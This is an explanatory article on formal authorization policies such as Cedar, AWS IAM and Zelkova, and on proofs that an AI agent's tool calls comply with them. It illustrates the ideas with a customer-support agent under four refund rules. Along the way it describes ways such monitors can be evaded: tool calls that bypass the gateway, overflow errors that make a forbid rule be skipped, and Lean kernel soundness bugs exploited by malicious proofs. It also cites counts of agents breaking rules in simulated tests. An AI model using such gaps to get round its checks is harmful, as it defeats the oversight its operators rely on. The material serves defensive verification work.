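# Formal permission policies and machine-checked proofs that an agent's actions comply with them

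## Permissions, policies and the claims that can be checked

A formal permission policy is a set of rules that determine which requests a computer system will carry out, written in a language precise enough for software to prove statements about the policy. Companies have long used permission rules to control what employees and programs may do with files and accounts. They now also apply these rules to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In principle, an agent could submit each proposed action with a machine-checked proof that the policy allows it. Whether a human overseer would learn more from that proof than from simply evaluating the policy depends on the exact statement proved and the assumptions behind it.

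### Who may do what

*Cedar* (Torlak, 2024) describes authorization as determining who can do what in an application with many users. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the paper's example is a shared to-do list. Without a policy language, the programmer writes the check into the function that fetches a list, testing whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, or one of its readers or editors. Other functions need similar checks, and anyone who later wants to know who can see what has to read them all. With a policy language, the rules are in one place, and the application calls an authorization engine, a program that evaluates the policy, to determine whether to go ahead.

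The application's question is a request, which in *AutoCedar*'s (2026) vocabulary specifies a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and a context (the circumstances). The answer usually depends on facts that the request does not contain, such as who owns the list. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined attribute-based access control as deciding requests by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against the policy.

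AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a policy for an agent's refund tool that permits the call if the user is John and the amount is under $500. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". The written requirement sets the limit at "$500 or less", so the engine would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500, and any proof about the policy would apply to the stricter rule rather than the written requirement.

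### Tool calls and the reference monitor

A language model produces text and cannot carry out an action such as a refund on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a model acts through tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema for its inputs. To call one, the model outputs the tool's name and a JSON object (a set of named values) containing the arguments. For a refund tool, these might be a ticket number, a recipient and an amount. The developer's code reads this output, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Tool calls take the same form in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, which also requires servers that offer tools to implement access controls.

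Ordinary code therefore holds a fully specified action before it happens, and a reference monitor checks the action at that point. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the monitor as a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The report required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson assessed GCOS III, an operating system of the time, against these requirements. GCOS III suspended its memory checks while the supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, and with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

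An agent's actions can easily bypass the monitor that is supposed to check them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the company's gateway intercepts the agent traffic that runs through it and evaluates each request before allowing access to the tool. The gateway cannot check calls that reach a tool by another route. A monitor inside the developer's program has a similar gap. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has normally finished by the time the program receives the response, so the monitor is too late to block it.

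Anderson also listed what the concept leaves out, beginning with identifying users. A monitor decides what a principal may do, but relies on something else to establish who the principal is.

### A support agent under four rules

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent that can read a customer's file, verify an identity, issue a refund and send an email. The company sets four rules.

- Rule A: a refund is at most 200 and goes only to the ticket's owner.
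- Rule B: the agent makes no refund before it has verified the customer's identity.
- Rule C: each ticket gets at most one refund.
- Rule D: nothing from a customer's file goes by email outside the company.

Agents break such rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to check the tool calls of agents that handled simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 268 were attempts to act on something the customer did not own, and 411 came out of order, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record. The models were small (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), so these counts can't be used to estimate how often the strongest current models would err.

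To apply rule A, the monitor needs only a single request and the ticket's owner, as recorded in the company's database. It compares the amount in the request with 200 and the recipient with the owner.

Rule B depends on the order of events, so a refund call that complies after a successful verification would break the rule before it, even with the same arguments. Temporal logic, which has operators for "earlier" and "since", can express such rules. Rule C needs a count that stays correct even when something fails. If the payment service times out, the monitor cannot determine whether the customer got the money, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. Sankar and colleagues' monitor therefore records an approved call before the tool runs, which blocks a repeat while the outcome is unknown.

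Rule D depends on the path the data has taken, which can't be determined from the email call or a count of earlier emails. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a command-line example. An agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second, so it attaches a sensitivity label to each file and copies the label whenever the file is copied. Taken literally, rule D would also stop the agent from emailing customers their own records, which the company may or may not have intended.

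Cedar is stateless by design, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on earlier steps. For rules B and C, the application can get around this by keeping the history itself and passing the engine a fact such as "identity verified: yes" or "refunds so far: 0". Each decision then looks as simple as one under rule A. But its correctness depends on the code that writes those facts, which a proof about the policy does not cover.

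### Proof assistants, solvers and what they leave to trust

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Cedar's developers and the builders of several agent monitors use one called Lean. Lean's kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms", according to The Lean Language Reference. A proof term is the complete proof, written in Lean's core language. People seldom write proof terms by hand. They usually use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and output a term. If a faulty tactic outputs a wrong term, the kernel rejects it.

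An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data and determines whether any values make it true. To check whether a policy keeps refunds within 200, an analyst asks the solver for a request above 200 that the policy allows. If no such request can exist, the limit holds for every request. Otherwise, the solver produces one as a concrete example of the fault.

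The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. It is large for agent monitors. Sistla and colleagues list the operating system, the layer that traces system calls, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, Lean's compiler and runtime, and Lean's kernel. The monitor in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) runs a compiled Lean core inside a Python program. Its guarantee depends on the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls along, and on the tools doing only what their descriptions declare.

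The proof checker is usually the most carefully examined item on such lists, but it can still be wrong. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and any other statement can then be proved from that one, including "the policy allows this refund". The release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe a July 2026 bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but the bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports three more soundness issues found by AI-driven adversarial testing. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two working exploits.

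These bugs matter more for agents than for mathematicians. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which need extra precautions. A proof written by an agent following instructions that an attacker hid in an email belongs in the second group. Sankar and colleagues avoid the problem by never letting the agent write Lean code, proofs or rules.

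### What makes a domain checkable

Mathematics in Lean is the standard example of a domain where claims can be checked without trusting their author. Each theorem is a formal statement with one exact meaning. Its assumptions are limited to a handful of standard axioms, and a script can list which of them the theorem uses. The kernel checks a proof with little computation, regardless of where the proof came from. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) calls this the de Bruijn criterion, under which trust rests on the kernel and the statement, never on the model that wrote the proof. No human reviewed any of the proofs in that project.

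The same conditions can hold for working software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped write proofs about the compiled code of xv6, a small operating system. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so the researchers did not inspect them, but they did have to make sure that the top-level theorem was worth proving. That theorem is one precise statement about the system's behaviour, much narrower than "xv6 has no bugs". *Keel* (2026) concerns small programs that users load into the core of Linux. A program can come with a certificate, a proof that it is safe to run, which Keel checks in time proportional to the certificate's length. Keel's developers also proved in Lean that the checker is sound.

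Authorization has a good candidate for the formal statement: policy P allows request r, given facts F. That needs a policy language with an exact definition, and several exist. It also has a cheap checker, since Lean's kernel could verify a derivation of the statement. (Researchers have explored requests that carry their own proofs under the name of proof-carrying authorization.)

The assumptions fit the comparison with mathematics less well. A mathematician's axioms are fixed, whereas F changes from call to call, and its members are readings from a database, such as that ticket 4471 belongs to Dana or that her identity check succeeded four minutes ago. Any of them can be out of date or wrong. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* treats this gap between proof and reality as something that security has and mathematics lacks. Authorization also differs in how long it takes to find an answer. A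 mathematical proof may take years to find and seconds to check, which makes it so valuable to people who could not have found it themselves. Torlak reports that a typical Cedar decision takes less than 10 microseconds. When evaluation is that fast, an overseer who has the policy and the facts can recompute the answer.

### Four claims

Suppose the monitor allowed a refund of 150 to Dana on ticket 4471. Calling this refund "formally verified" could mean any of four things.

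| Claim | What it covers | For the support agent | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine decides correctly | Every policy, request and set of facts | The engine answers "allow" exactly when the policy language's definition does | The definition, the compiler and the machine |
| The policy has a given property | One policy, every request and set of facts | No request for more than 200 gets through | That the property is the one the company cares about |
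| This action is allowed | One policy, one request, one set of facts | The policy allows 150 to Dana on ticket 4471 | That the facts are true and the policy is right |
| Every run complies | One policy, every sequence of actions the agent could take | No run contains two refunds on one ticket | That every action passes the monitor and tools do only what they declare |

A proof about the engine holds whether or not the policy is a good one. Sankar and colleagues proved that their evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history of events satisfies the policy's definition in temporal logic. Lean checks those proofs once, when it builds the policy, and the monitor doesn't construct any for individual tool calls. If the company had typed 2,000 instead of 200 in rule A, the theorem would still hold and the engine would approve refunds of 1,900.

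A proof about the policy can catch that mistake if someone thinks to state the property. It would also have caught the error in AWS's example. A solver checking whether the policy permits every refund by John up to and including 500 dollars would return 500 as the counterexample. Sistla and colleagues prove such properties in Lean, for instance that a policy prevents network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

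For a single action under rule A, the proof takes two steps, showing that 150 is at most 200 and that the recipient, Dana, owns ticket 4471. The engine makes the same two comparisons when it evaluates the rule. If someone has already proved the engine correct, its "allow" implies that the policy allows the action, with no further proof. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that does produce kernel-checked proofs about single tool calls. It takes a denied call, looks for a nearby version that the policy would admit, and returns that version with a proof. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls that the monitor had denied because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They ran it on recorded denials, and each proof holds only for the facts and history of the moment, so a repaired call would still have to go through the monitor.

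An overseer would most like to have a claim that covers every run, and one can build it up step by step. If the monitor admits only actions that the policy allows given the history so far, and records each one correctly, then no run of any length contains a forbidden action. Sankar and colleagues draw this conclusion for their own monitor, provided that its observations faithfully reflect the environment and that every consequential tool call passes through it. Lean checks the reasoning about the decision, but operators have to establish by other means that both conditions hold in their particular installation.

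## Cedar and the proofs about its decisions

A proof that a policy engine decides correctly needs a definition of the correct decision. Cedar's definition is short enough to state in full. Cedar's developers wrote it in Lean and proved several theorems about it. Companies run a separate program, written in Rust, which is checked against the Lean version only by testing.

### Rules, entities and decisions

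A Cedar policy is a set of rules (Cedar's own documentation calls each rule a policy). Each rule has an effect, which is either "permit" or "forbid", and a scope, which limits the principals, actions and resources it applies to. Optional conditions add further tests, usually on attributes. Rule A, under which a refund is at most 200 and goes only to the ticket's owner, could look like this:

```
permit (
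  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  context.recipient == resource.owner
};
```

Here the context contains the tool call's arguments. Cedar's ordinary number type holds only whole numbers, so a company that refunds fractions of a dollar would record refunds in cents or use Cedar's separate decimal type.

Principals, actions and resources are all entities. An entity has a type and an identifier, as in `Ticket::"4471"`, and it can have attributes, such as an owner, and parents, such as a team. The application gives the engine this data in an entity store, which supplies most of the facts behind a decision. The test `principal in Team::"refunds"` succeeds if the principal is that team or has it as an ancestor, so one rule can grant a permission to everyone in a team and its sub-teams. Equality compares only types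 and identifiers, so Cedar's *Basic policy construction in Cedar* warns that if user jane leaves and someone else later gets the same identifier, the newcomer gets every permission the old rules granted to jane.

The language has no general loops and no side effects, which keeps evaluation fast and guarantees that it ends. In *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presents the language, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues measured it on three example applications as about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages. (Cedar's own developers ran this comparison.)

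To evaluate a rule, the engine joins the scope tests and the conditions with "and" into a single expression. It then combines the results. For a policy P, a request r and facts F:

> P allows r given F if and only if at least one permit rule in P evaluates to true on r and F, and no forbid rule in P does.

In every other case the engine denies the request. Suppose that the support agent proposes a refund of 150 to Dana on ticket 4471, and that the permit rule above is the whole policy. The engine proceeds as follows:

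1. The principal is `Agent::"support"` and the action is `Action::"IssueRefund"`, so both scope tests give true. The scope names no resource, so any resource passes.
2. `context.amount` is 150, and `150 <= 200` gives true.
3. The engine looks up `resource.owner` in the entity store and finds `Customer::"dana"`. The recipient in the context is the same entity, so the last test gives true.
4. One permit rule is true and no forbid rule is, so the decision is "allow".

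For a refund of 250, the scope tests succeed again, but `250 <= 200` is false, so the engine never looks up the owner. Because no permit rule is true, the decision is "deny".

The second request fails only because nothing else permits it. If a colleague later adds a rule that lets the support agent do anything, the engine will allow the refund of 250, since a permit rule can't take permissions away. To make the limit survive such additions, the company can write it as a forbid rule:

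```
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
unless {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  context.recipient == resource.owner
};
```

For the two refunds above, this policy gives the same answers as before.

### When a forbid rule fails to evaluate

The two versions of rule A behave very differently when evaluating them causes an error. If the author types `context.amuont` instead of `context.amount`, evaluating the rule produces an error instead of true or false, because the context has no such attribute. The engine then ignores the rule when it makes its decision, which Cedar's *How Cedar authorization works* calls "skip on error".

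In the first version, the engine skips the only permit rule and denies every refund, so customers complain and somebody finds the typo. In the second version, the engine skips the forbid rule but the broad permit rule still applies, so the agent can refund 5,000 to anyone, and the mistake may go unnoticed for some time.

Skipping a forbid rule that fails with an error is consistent with the theorem that forbid overrides permit, because the theorem covers only forbid rules that evaluate to true. The behavior is also deliberate. According to a comment in *cedar-policy-core 4.11.0*, part of Cedar's production engine, the developers debated other ways of handling errors but implemented only skipping. If the engine instead denied every request for which some rule fails, one faulty rule could lock out everyone it applies to. The engine returns the identifiers of any failed rules with its decision,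 so a cautious application could refuse to act on an "allow" that comes with errors.

Cedar's main protection is the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. It needs a schema, which declares the types of entity, their attributes, and the kinds of request that can occur:

```
entity Agent;
entity Customer;
entity Ticket { owner: Customer };
action IssueRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
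  resource: [Ticket],
  context: { amount: Long, recipient: Customer }
};
```

The validator type-checks the rule against every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema permits. With this schema it rejects `context.amuont`, because the context of a refund has no such attribute. If the schema also had an action for reading customer files, the validator would check the forbid rule for that action too. A customer file might have no owner attribute, but the validator would find that `action == Action::"IssueRefund"` is false for that action and skip the rest of the expression, as the engine would. Skipping it prevents many false alarms.

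An attribute may also be optional. If some tickets have no owner, the schema declares `owner?: Customer`, and the validator rejects any rule that reads `resource.owner` without first testing `resource has owner`. This prevents the error, but the author must still decide whether to allow refunds on tickets without an owner, and the validator accepts either choice. Adding `resource has owner &&` inside the "unless" clause above makes the engine deny these refunds. A forbid rule with the condition `when { resource has owner && context.recipient != resource.owner }` does not block them.

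Cutler and colleagues describe validated rules as "(mostly) error-free", and the exceptions matter for agents. The guarantee holds only if requests and entity stores match the schema and every entity that a rule or request refers to exists in the store. It also doesn't cover arithmetic overflow. Context7's copy of Cedar's operator reference gives the example `9223372036854775807 * 2`, which passes validation but fails when the engine evaluates it. Suppose a company sets its refund limit in cents, with a forbid rule that applies when `context.amount * 100 > 20000`. An amount of 10^17 makes the multiplication overflow, so the engine skips the rule and a broad permit rule lets the refund through. The payment service would presumably reject such a sum, but the agent chooses the amount, so anyone who can manipulate the agent can trigger the error on purpose. Writing the limit as a permit rule,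 as in the first version, avoids the problem.

### What Cedar's developers proved in Lean

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean. It is an executable program that defines how Cedar evaluates rules, combines them and validates them. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved about it:

- **Forbid overrides permit.** If any forbid rule is true, the engine denies the request.
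- **Default deny.** If no permit rule is true, the engine denies the request.
- **Explicit allow.** If the engine allows a request, some permit rule was true.
- **Order independence.** Neither the order of the rules nor duplicates among them can change the decision.
- **Sound slicing.** Evaluating only the rules that the engine selects as relevant gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
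- **Validation soundness.** If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it never produces a type error (for requests and data that match the schema).
- **Termination.** Every Cedar function finishes.

The properties of the decision are easy to prove because the definition is only a few lines long. Default deny and explicit allow are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent. The properties are also weaker than they look, since an unusable engine that denied every request would satisfy the first four. The definition rules out such an engine because it requires an "allow" when a permit rule is true and no forbid rule is. The definition is therefore the better place to learn what Cedar decides, and the theorems serve as checks that it behaves as its authors expected.

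A large application may have thousands of rules, and evaluating all of them for every request would be slow, so the engine uses slicing to select only the rules that could apply. It files each rule under the principal and the resource that the rule's scope names, or under "any" where the scope names none. For Dana's refund, it retrieves the rules whose principal is the support agent, one of the agent's ancestors or "any", and whose resource is ticket 4471, one of the ticket's ancestors or "any". Every other rule names a principal or resource that the request does not match, so it can't apply. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average when the application created its individual permissions from templates. The proof matters because slicing that missed a relevant forbid rule would allow requests that the policy denies.

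Proving validation soundness took the most work. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the proof is 4,686 lines long and took 18 person-days. The proofs about evaluation and authorization total 347 lines.

The developers first used another language, Dafny, in which an SMT solver finds most of the proofs automatically. That worked well for simple properties of the decision. Cedar's *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (2023), the proposal to switch, argued that this automation was poorly suited to theorems about the language as a whole, such as validation soundness. Proofs of such theorems have to spell out their steps in detail to keep working as the software changes, and a proof assistant like Lean suits that style better. The developers accepted the proposal on 24 October 2023 and retired the Dafny version with a release on 8 March 2024. AWS says it also chose Lean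 because Lean runs fast enough to test against, has large libraries of reusable proofs, and requires trust only in its small kernel.

### Testing the Rust engine against the model

The theorems are about the Lean model, but applications that use Cedar get their decisions from a Rust program. In 2024 the Rust program had 15,693 lines of production code, compared with 1,673 for the model. It contains optimizations, error messages and parsers that the model leaves out.

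Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap with proofs. They could have run the Lean model itself, which Lean compiles to C. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and debugging a failure could mean reading machine-generated C. They also could have proved the Rust code correct directly, but they judged that the tools for this were not ready, because the tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library and had trouble with large programs. That judgement may be out of date, since *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) uses Aeneas, one of the tools they rejected.

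Cedar's developers use a process they call verification-guided development. They prove properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the Rust program on millions of random inputs and compare the answers. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong. The developers run these tests every day, for six hours per target, and release a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

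A random rule and a random request would usually have nothing to do with each other, so they would test little of the program. The test generator therefore creates a schema first, then entities that fit it, and then rules and requests about those entities. Even so, the developers found that 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". They added a second generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

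By the time their paper appeared in July 2024, the developers had found 4 bugs while working on the proofs and 21 through testing. In six of the 21, the Rust program and the model made different authorization decisions. In one of these, the Rust program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not, which could matter for a rule that permits requests only from certain addresses. In another, the model was at fault because it rejected a valid address. Ten more bugs were in the parser, which turns text into rules, or in the comparison of the two validators. The rest were in the formatter and in the validator's protection against type errors.

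The proofs and the tests caught different mistakes. While proving termination, the developers discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Testing had missed this because such inputs were extremely unlikely to come up at random. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying was an error in how the Rust program computed `in`, which checks membership in a team or folder and is used in many real policies. They fixed all of these bugs, but the list shows that the two programs can agree on millions of tests and still disagree on other inputs.

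The comparison does not cover some code, such as CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) recorded a flaw in CedarJava that could, under certain circumstances, make it confuse one type of data with another as the data passed between Java and Rust.

Cedar's production engine is therefore well tested, but when it returns "allow", no theorem proves that the policy allows the action. A company that wanted stronger evidence about an individual refund could run the same request through the Lean model. It would then rely on Lean's compiler instead of on the two programs agreeing. In testing, the Lean model's median time was 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust program.

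### Amazon's verified IAM engine

Amazon took the other route for a much larger system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls access to AWS. Its engine handles requests to more than 200 services. IAM's policy language is older than Cedar but uses a very similar decision rule, under which a request needs an applicable "allow" and any applicable "deny" overrides it. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025) describe spending four years replacing this engine with one that they proved correct. Services called the engine a billion times per second, and AWS's Security Blog now puts the figure at over 1.2 billion.

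The old engine was a Java program, and customers relied on its behaviour, so that behaviour was effectively the specification. The researchers wrote it down in Dafny as a simple, slow definition and proved 52 lemmas about it, including that a "deny" overrides every "allow". They then wrote a fast implementation, also in Dafny, and proved that it gives the same answer as the definition on every input. For example, the definition of matching text against a wildcard pattern, such as `photo-*.jpg`, is a few lines long but can take exponential time. The fast version takes at most quadratic time and needs 220 lines, about half of them for the proof. Finally, the researchers translated the implementation into Java with a compiler they built for the purpose.

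Before the launch, they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the decisions. This exposed seven differences. All seven came from the specification, and none from the proofs or the tools. In one, the researchers had left out milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, but the old engine used them, and this changed some decisions. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, and Amazon switched to it in early 2024. The average time per decision fell by 65%. (The researchers did not publish absolute times.)

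These results are good evidence that a proof can ensure that an implementation matches its specification, even at this scale. They also show that a proof can't determine whether the specification is right. The researchers checked the specification against a system that already worked, which a company writing its first rules for an agent would not have.

Chakarov and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Cedar, say that their engine gives higher assurance than Cedar that the running code matches its specification. But their guarantee also has unproved parts. Nobody proved the compiler from Dafny to Java correct, and random testing found several bugs in it, which the researchers fixed. The proofs also assume that Java's standard libraries behave as 1,557 lines of Dafny describe them. The proofs were hard to maintain, too. Most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof,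 which delayed deployment by up to 14 days until the researchers rewrote the most fragile proofs. Cedar's developers had wanted to avoid this kind of fragility when they moved to Lean, although their theorems were about a language rather than a fast implementation.

### Cedar in front of agents' tools

AWS offers Cedar for controlling AI agents through Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service's gateway denies every tool call unless a Cedar rule permits it. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates a schema from the gateway's list of tools and requires every rule to validate against it, so a misspelled argument name can't silently disable a forbid rule. The amount limit in rule A carries over because the rule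 can read the tool's arguments. The recipient check is harder because the resource in AWS's refund example is the gateway, not a ticket, so the rule has no `resource.owner` to look up. If the customer has logged in, the rule could compare the recipient with the user name in the login token. Otherwise the owner might have to arrive as an argument, which the agent fills in. Rules can also depend on a model's judgement. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that compare a threshold with scores between 0 and 1 from Guardrails, AWS's content-filtering service. Cedar's theorems still apply to such a rule, but they don't establish whether the score is right.

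## Proving what a policy allows: Zelkova and Cedar's analyses

Even a correct engine approves whatever a mistaken policy allows. Evaluating the policy checks only one request at a time, and nobody can try every amount, recipient and ticket. If someone first translates the policy and the question about it into a formula, an SMT solver can give an overseer a proof that covers every request. Amazon has run such analyses on its customers' policies for years, and its newer tools for Cedar come with proofs that the analysis is correct.

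### Comparing two versions of the refund limit

The analyst writes the policy as a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows, adds the negation of the property, and asks the solver for values that make the whole formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for every request.

For rule A, let *a* be the amount, *r* the recipient and *o* the ticket's owner. The permit rule for refunds becomes:

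> Old: a ≤ 200 and r = o

To check that no refund exceeds 200, the analyst gives the solver "Old and a > 200". This has no solution, because *a* can't be both at most 200 and above it. The result doesn't depend on the company's database, since it covers every possible owner of every possible ticket. An overseer who has it knows that the limit holds even if the ticket records are wrong. (Whether the money goes to the right person still depends on the recorded owner being the real one.)

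The check that every refund is above zero fails. The solver can return the counterexample a = −50, because the rule doesn't exclude negative amounts.

Now suppose the company tightens the rule, so that refunds above 100 also need a supervisor's approval. The application passes this fact in the context as `approved`, and a colleague writes:

```
when {
  context.amount <= 100 ||
  context.approved && context.amount <= 200 &&
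  context.recipient == resource.owner
};
```

The new version should allow nothing that the old one refused, so the old version can serve as the specification. With *s* for the supervisor's approval, the new condition is:

> New: a ≤ 100 or (s and a ≤ 200 and r = o)

The solver looks for values that make "New and not Old" true. Every request that satisfies the part in brackets also satisfies Old, so a solution must have a ≤ 100. Old is then false only if the recipient is not the owner. The solver might therefore return a refund of 100 on Dana's ticket that goes to Mallory. In Cedar, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so the colleague's rule checks the recipient only for the approved refunds. A tester who tried many amounts, always with the right recipient, would have missed this error.

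Brackets around the two tests on the amount repair the rule:

> Fixed: (a ≤ 100 or (s and a ≤ 200)) and r = o

"Fixed and not Old" has no solution, but "Old and not Fixed" does, such as an unapproved refund of 150 to Dana. The repaired rule is therefore strictly less permissive than the old one, as the company intended.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that makes this comparison for Cedar. It classifies the new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Two policies are incomparable when each allows something the other refuses, as with the colleague's first attempt and the old rule. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has one rule that lets users view their own photos and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into two permit rules and a forbid rule for private files. The tool reports that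 the new policy is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. When the developer moves the privacy test into an "unless" clause on the second permit rule, the two versions become equivalent.

### Zelkova's encoding of IAM policies

Zelkova is Amazon's tool for analysing policies in the IAM language, which controls access to AWS. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it turns a policy into a formula. An IAM policy is a list of "allow" and "deny" statements, so the outer formula is simple:

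> (some allow statement matches the request) and not (some deny statement matches it)

Each statement lists principals, actions and resources, and may add conditions. A request matches the statement if its principal, action and resource each fit an entry in the corresponding list and every condition holds.

Most of these tests compare text. In IAM patterns, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into simple tests, so `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". The pattern `ab*bc` becomes "starts with ab, ends with bc, and is not abc", because "abc" passes the first two tests without matching the pattern. For patterns with more than two `*` or any `?`, Zelkova uses regular expressions, because simple tests can't always capture the order of the parts. For `a*b*c*d`, the tests "starts with a, contains b, contains c,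 ends with d" would also accept text in which the c comes before the b, such as "acbd".

Conditions on internet addresses become formulas over bit vectors, which are fixed-length sequences of bits. For example, the range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0. To test whether an address is in the range, the formula sets the address's last 8 bits to zero and checks whether the result equals 11.22.33.0.

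The wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, so a solver can fail on some policies. Backes and colleagues give a small example in which every text that matches `ab*b*b*b` also matches `a*b*b*b`, because the first `*` in the second pattern can match the extra b. Neither Z3 nor CVC4, two widely used solvers, could determine this.

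AWS therefore built its own extension of Z3 for regular expressions. Zelkova runs it alongside the two standard solvers and uses the first answer. If all three run out of time, which is rare, Zelkova returns "unknown". On a million randomly chosen questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds. According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), Amazon's systems now call Zelkova a billion times a day.

Services that use Zelkova must decide what to do when a solver runs out of time. The service that blocks public access to stored files treats the files as public, which locks out legitimate users but exposes nothing. So if a new version of a solver is slower and times out on a policy, the policy's owner can lose access without having changed anything.

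### Who writes the property

Zelkova's basic operation checks whether one policy is no more permissive than another, so users can state a property as a policy. Suppose a university wants people to read its files only from its own network. An administrator can write a policy that allows reading only from that network and all other actions from anywhere, then use Zelkova to check that the real policy allows nothing more.

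Few customers will write such a policy, let alone check that it expresses what they want. AWS spared them the work in two ways. The first was a set of built-in checks for common questions, such as whether anyone on the internet can write to a storage bucket. The console for Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, uses one of these checks to label each bucket "Public" or "Not public".

The second was IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019. It lists who has access and leaves the customer to judge whether they should have it. Its algorithm, stratified predicate abstraction, uses Zelkova to summarize everything a policy permits.

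Consider a policy that allows requests from networks A and B, as well as requests from organization 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The algorithm starts with the broadest description, "any network, any organization". It asks Zelkova whether this description includes an allowed request that no narrower description would cover. It does not, so the algorithm tries the descriptions one level down:

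- "Network A" becomes a finding, because the policy allows requests from there even by organizations that it never mentions.
- "Organization 2" becomes a finding, because its requests succeed even from networks that the policy never mentions.
- "Network B" is too broad, since only organization 1 can get in from there. The algorithm narrows it to "network B and organization 1", which becomes a finding.
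- "Organization 1" is also too broad. Its requests succeed only from networks A and B, which the other findings already cover.

The customer reads three findings instead of nine combinations of network and organization. Together the findings cover every request the policy allows, so a customer who approves all three has not overlooked any allowed request. They also cover a few requests the policy denies, such as organization 2's requests from network B. The algorithm could exclude these only by adding exceptions, and AWS preferred to keep the findings readable.

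Zelkova is sound but not complete, according to Torlak. If it reports that a policy has a property, the policy has it, but a violation it reports may not be real. Erring this way is better when checking for public access, since a false alarm is inconvenient but a missed violation could expose private data.

Zelkova's soundness also depends on whether its encoding matches the IAM engine's behavior, which AWS has tested but not proved. Zelkova also analyzes only one policy at a time, while real decisions often involve several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace, in account 111, wants to read from a bucket in account 222. Ace's own policy allows this. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 but doesn't mention Ace. The engine allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace.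 Zelkova, applied to the bucket's policy alone, finds that Ace has no access. An analyst who combined the answers for the two policies with "and" would wrongly conclude that Ace can't read from the bucket.

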